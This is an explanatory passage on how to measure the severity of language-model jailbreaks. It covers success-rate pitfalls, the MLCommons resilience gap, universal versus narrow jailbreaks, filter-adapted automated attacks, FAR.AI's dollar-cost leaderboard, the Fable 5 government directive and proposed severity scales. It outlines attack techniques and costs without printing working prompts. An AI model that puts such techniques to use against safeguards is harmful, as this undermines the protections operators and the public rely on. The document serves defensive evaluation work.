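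Attackers' ability to switch to another model changes which attacks deserve the most attention from the operator of a customer assistant. Someone who wants malicious code can get it more easily from an unrestricted model than from Transurban's assistant, Lex, so a refusal by Lex mainly protects Transurban's reputation. But an attacker who wants a stranger's travel history or a cancelled toll fine has to keep trying to get it from Transurban, because no other model can provide either.

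## How cheap and how broad a jailbreak must be to matter

An attacker who can switch between models will probably choose the one that is easiest to jailbreak. How much a jailbreak matters therefore depends on how hard it is to find and how many requests it works on. Most studies report attack success rate, which measures neither.

### What an attack success rate leaves out

To calculate the rate, researchers take a list of n forbidden requests, r₁ to rₙ, and turn each one into a jailbreak prompt xᵢ. They send the prompts to the model M and average the verdicts of the judge J, each of which is 1 or 0:

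ASR = (1/n) × Σ J(M(xᵢ), rᵢ)

A jailbreak's measured success rate depends heavily on the test setup. Allowing 50 attempts at each request can turn a 2% rate into 64%, as in the earlier example. The choice of requests matters as much, because models answer some of them without a jailbreak. In the *JailbreakRadar* tests, models answered 94% of questions about undisclosed AI use without one, so a list full of such questions makes any attack look strong.

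The judge's mistakes can push the rate up or down. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report from the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, compared their automatic judge with human labels on 600 replies. The judge wrongly counted 2.3% of failures as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes. If the true success rate is p, such a judge records

0.764p + 0.023(1 − p).

An attack that really works 5% of the time has a measured success rate of 6.0%, and more than a third of its recorded successes are false. The measured rate for one that really works 50% of the time is only 39%.

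Even an accurate success rate is weak evidence that an attack works reliably. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK* that an attack can score well and then fail when somebody repeats it, and that two attacks with similar rates may exploit different weaknesses and require different defences. When they compared 13 attacks on seven measures, the results often contradicted conclusions drawn from the success rate alone.

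### Asking each question twice

In October 2026 the benchmark consortium MLCommons published a test that supplies the missing baseline. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, sent each harmful request to a model plainly and then in versions altered by known jailbreak techniques. The same judges scored both sets of replies. The difference is the "resilience gap":

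gap = share of safe replies to plain requests − share of safe replies under attack.

The researchers tested eight models whose weights are public. They used 264 requests, 24 for each of 11 kinds of harm, and sent every prompt as a single message. The results cover 11 attack techniques and exclude a twelfth that the judges could not handle.

The share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. The increase was largest for violent crime and for weapons that kill indiscriminately. Role-play prompts were effective, as were prompts that put the request inside a template or a data format.

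The average conceals a large difference between models. The three smaller ones, with 31 billion parameters or fewer, had a mean gap of about 21 points. If all eight models count equally, the five larger ones must have averaged

(8 × 7.57 − 3 × 21) / 5 ≈ −0.5 points.

The attacks made almost no net difference to the larger models, and three of them gave fewer unsafe replies under attack than to plain requests. In an earlier version of the benchmark, by contrast, MLCommons found that none of 39 models did as well under attack as in its ordinary safety test. But the two versions tested different models, and eight models are too few to establish a trend.

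Attacks can do harm even when the gap is zero or negative. Suppose a model answers ten of 100 plain requests. Under attack, it detects the jailbreak wording and refuses those ten, but answers ten others it had refused. Its gap is zero, but an attacker could get all 20 answers by sending the first ten requests plainly and disguising the other ten. Maple and colleagues mention detection of jailbreak wording as a possible cause of the negative gaps, along with judging errors and models' failure to understand the altered prompts. They sent the same requests both ways, so they could also count the requests that each model refused when asked plainly but answered under attack, which would be more useful to a defender than the gap.

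The judges tended to mark safe replies as unsafe, but if they did this equally often in both conditions, the paired design removes most of the error by subtracting one condition's score from the other's. Averaging over 11 techniques understates what a real attacker could achieve, because an attacker would use only the best one.

### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

A narrow jailbreak gets a model to do one forbidden thing, whereas a universal one works for most requests in a domain. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds a milder category, the minor jailbreak. Anthropic's filters block some probably harmless requests as a safety margin, and a minor jailbreak gets answers only to those.

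Breadth matters because, as Davies notes, a serious harmful project takes many exchanges with the model. Suppose a universal exploit costs $278 to find and works on 54 of 72 requests. That is about $5 per successful request. A narrow exploit that costs $50 and works on only one request is about ten times as expensive per request. But a customer who only wants a toll assistant to cancel one fine doesn't need the extra breadth and would choose the $50 exploit.

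Researchers haven't agreed on how broad a universal jailbreak must be. FAR.AI requires success on three quarters of the requests in at least one domain. The active monitoring method of Piet and colleagues, described earlier, requires a jailbreak to cover at least five of ten kinds of harm. Any such cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, since an attacker would hardly notice the difference between an exploit that works 74% of the time and one that works 76%.

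### Cost as a measure of security

If skilled testers eventually break every system, the success rate can't show which is safest, but the effort required can. In results from the GPT-5 period that Davies presented, AISI's testers broke every system they tried, but they needed about 10 minutes to get ordinary harmful content and five hours to get help with biological misuse. The time needed to break some models rose from 10 minutes to seven hours within six months.

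More capable models were not much harder to jailbreak. Differences in capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). Davies attributes the improvement in resistance to safety engineering. Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones.

Hours are a natural unit for human testers, but they depend on who is doing the testing. Automated attacks allow a more exact comparison.

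### Equal limits for every attack

Boreiko and colleagues first proposed a threat model in 2024 that compares automated attacks under the same limits on computation and on how far the prompt departs from natural text. They measure computation in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs, so the result doesn't depend on the attacker's hardware.

For the text limit, they counted how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs in a trillion tokens of websites, books, code and other writing. The estimated probability that token w follows token v is

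P(w | v) = count of "v w" / count of "v",

with a small correction for pairs that never occur. The filter then moves through a prompt eight tokens at a time and calculates the perplexity of each group:

PPL = (1/P(w₂ | w₁) × 1/P(w₃ | w₂) × … × 1/P(w₈ | w₇))^(1/7)

A perplexity of 1,000 means that each token was, on average, as hard to predict as a random pick from 1,000 options. The filter rejects prompts that reach 38,276, a very loose limit.

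The table sets the earlier result for random search beside the average success rates of the other four attacks on the same ten models.

| Attack | Original, no filter | Adapted, with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 89% | 82% |
| Gradient-guided search (GCG) | 28% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | 22% | 19% |
| Rewriting by another language model (PAIR) | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | 10% | 10% |

Researchers had often dismissed the two kinds of search because the strings they produced looked like gibberish. Once adapted, both still did better than PAIR, which produced natural-looking text from the start. Random search also needed the least computation. A defender who ranked the attacks by how readable their prompts were would therefore have prepared for a weaker attack.

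For the same amount of computation, attacks adapted to the filter still succeeded less often against safety-trained models than the original attacks had without it. Against Llama 2 7B, the success rate of random search fell from 82% to 63%. A filter that takes little computation to run may therefore be worth having even if an informed attacker can get around it.

Computation is a poor measure of the cost of attacking a commercial chat service, because an attacker may spend far more on messages and replacement accounts than on computing. The models in this comparison were also small and are now old.

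### FAR.AI's price list

FAR.AI's leaderboard, published in July 2026, gives the cost of a jailbreak in dollars. Timm and colleagues collected 67 jailbreak techniques, most of them from research papers, code repositories and online communities. They rewrote most of these, because companies tend to block exact copies of well-known prompts. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. For each model, software assembled 1,000 attacks at random, and an experienced tester designed another 500.

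The requests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Running every attack on every request would have been too expensive, so the researchers used three stages, with a separate decision for each domain:

1. Each attack faced eight requests in the domain and had to succeed on at least four.
2. The survivors faced 24 new requests and had to succeed on at least 12.
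3. The remaining attacks faced all 72 requests, and those that succeeded on at least 54 counted as universal.

This process loses few good attacks. One that works on exactly 75% of requests has about a 97% chance of passing the first stage.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
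| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

The low prices apply to an attacker who has FAR.AI's software and combines techniques at random. About one in 16 random attacks was universal on Grok, and one in 56 on Gemini. Of the attacks the expert designed, 77% were universal on Grok and 46% on Gemini, so someone with that experience would usually need one to three tries.

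The true number of universal jailbreaks is probably higher, because the judge misses many real successes. If its average error rates applied to every attack, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests for the judge to record a 75% success rate. However, Timm and colleagues did not check whether the answers were accurate, so an attacker might pay $58 for an exploit that produces detailed but wrong answers.

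*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, overstates one result by describing the $58 attack on Grok as getting harmful information in every domain. The technical report counts an attack as universal if it passes in a single domain, and the universal attacks found by random search tended to work in only one. The announcement lists a price of $24 for Grok's weakest domain, cyber.

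A newer model was not always safer. The expert found ten universal jailbreaks for biological requests on the older Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. But Grok 4.5 had similar or higher numbers in the other four domains. An operator who upgrades from one version to the next should test each domain separately.

### Why $14,200 is only a lower bound

The $14,200 is a statistical estimate of how much an attacker would probably have to spend, and it could be far too low for an attacker who uses random combinations. A search that finds nothing in 1,000 attempts doesn't prove there is nothing to find. If 0.3% of random attacks were universal, the chance of 1,000 failures in a row would be

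0.997^1000 ≈ 5%.

The test can therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 0.3%, or one attack in 333. Multiplying the number of attempts this rate implies by the cost per attempt gives a minimum price. FAR.AI's calculation also corrects for jailbreaks that largely duplicate each other. According to Timm and colleagues, other ways of estimating the cost change the dollar figures but not the models' ranking.

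The bound applies only to this way of searching. The leaderboard leaves out attacks that adapt to the target's replies, although Timm and colleagues say these can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. It also tested the models as chat services without tools. A skilled person could find a universal jailbreak for much less than $14,200. At a hypothetical $300 an hour, the seven hours that AISI needed for some earlier models would cost $2,100. With GPT-5.6 Sol itself, AISI often needed only hours, though it had inside information.

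All four companies have since released newer models, and later tests measure different things. On December 1, the security company Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker of AI risks with 17 self-funded benchmarks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers who hid instructions in outside content compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon only 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, compared with 94.3% for an open model from Nvidia. These results concern indirect prompt injection, so they don't show that Gemini 4 has fixed the weaknesses FAR.AI found in Gemini 3.1 Pro.

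The tracker also reports that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure. FAR.AI used fixed prompts, so it could not have measured this effect. This is another reason not to treat $14,200 as the price of a jailbreak for a persistent attacker.

### The Fable 5 directive

In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government disagreed about how serious a narrow jailbreak can be. On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks.

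On June 12, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those working for the company. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for every customer.

Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the Trump administration said it had acted on national security grounds, fearing that hostile actors could jailbreak the models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order gave no details, and officials had provided only verbal evidence of a jailbreak.

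Anthropic later traced the order to a report by researchers at Amazon. They had found prompts that made Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit it. Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and said it amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. In Anthropic's tests, three other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

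On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations, which Bove puts at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 became available worldwide again on July 1, nearly three weeks after the order. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the Commerce Department acted after Anthropic had agreed to security commitments, including giving the government earlier access to powerful new models for testing. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with the company to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests.

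Anthropic also trained a new filter, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but blocks harmless programming requests more often too.

On the public evidence, Anthropic has the better case about this jailbreak. If attackers could get the same help from GPT-5.5, disabling Fable 5 took nothing away from them. It also deprived people who repair software of a useful tool, as Katie Moussouris argued. But nearly all the public detail comes from Anthropic, which had a lot of money at stake and was preparing to go public.

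There is also a reasonable argument for caution. Fable 5's safeguards are the main barrier between its users and the abilities of Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Officials who learned of a gap three days after the launch could not have known how much further it went. That would justify an urgent investigation, and perhaps a short restriction in the meantime. An order that gave Anthropic no technical details is harder to justify, because the company needed them to fix the problem.

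The government's concern may have gone beyond this one jailbreak. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

### What severity should depend on

A shared way to rate jailbreaks might have shortened the dispute. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave writes from experience at FAR.AI that companies listen to reports of jailbreaks but contest how severe the jailbreaks are and set their own deadlines for fixing them.

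In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical) and combines scores for four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools;
- how many different tasks it works on;
- how little effort it takes to turn it into a real attack;
- how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, later proposed a very similar system. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the forum is taking comments until December 21 and advises against relying on the system before then.

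Both proposals give the most weight to added capability. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software, disclosed in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw at that time would have been severe. The same jailbreak would rate 0 today because every security scanner detects Log4Shell. By this standard, the Fable 5 jailbreak that Amazon reported would also rate 0 if Anthropic's tests are right.

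If jailbreaks are measured against existing tools, a company with strong safeguards could rate a broad jailbreak of its own model as adding nothing because a competitor's equally capable model costs $58 to jailbreak. Each company could then point to the others, and none would have a reason to fix the problem first. The forum partly answers this by saying that a score of zero doesn't make a jailbreak harmless or mean that a company should ignore it. An older scale, 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, instead rates a jailbreak as more severe if it works on models from many companies. That is sensible for deciding which techniques the whole industry should fix, but added capability is a better guide to whether one company should withdraw a model.

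Neither the Anthropic draft nor the forum's proposal separately scores the chance that a company will detect the attack, which can differ greatly between two jailbreaks with the same price. In FAR.AI's random search, finding one universal jailbreak on Gemini took about 56 attacks, each of which sent 40 harmful requests in the first stage alone. A company that monitored its accounts could notice those 2,200-plus requests about weapons and hacking long before the search succeeded. Someone who gets the finished jailbreak from a friend may need only a few messages. Detection therefore works better against people who search for jailbreaks than against those who copy them, and a leak can make a jailbreak much more dangerous even if the prompt stays the same.

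A rough formula shows how these considerations combine:

expected harm ≈ people who can get and afford the jailbreak × tasks it opens to each × added harm per task × chance that nobody stops them in time

Multiplying scores makes more sense here than adding them, because a jailbreak that adds no harm is harmless however many people have it. Anthropic's draft makes an exception for this case by stopping at 0 if the jailbreak adds no capability.

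The formula also explains why a jailbreak can be narrow and still matter a great deal to an operator. Suppose a prompt posted on a forum makes a toll company's assistant cancel a $200 fine, and 1,000 drivers use it once each. If the company catches 90% of the cancellations in time, it loses

1,000 × 1 × $200 × 0.1 = $20,000.

This prompt would score very low on a scale for cyberattacks, since it requires no hacking skill and works on only one task. The company could prevent the loss by having its billing software reject any cancellation an employee has not approved.
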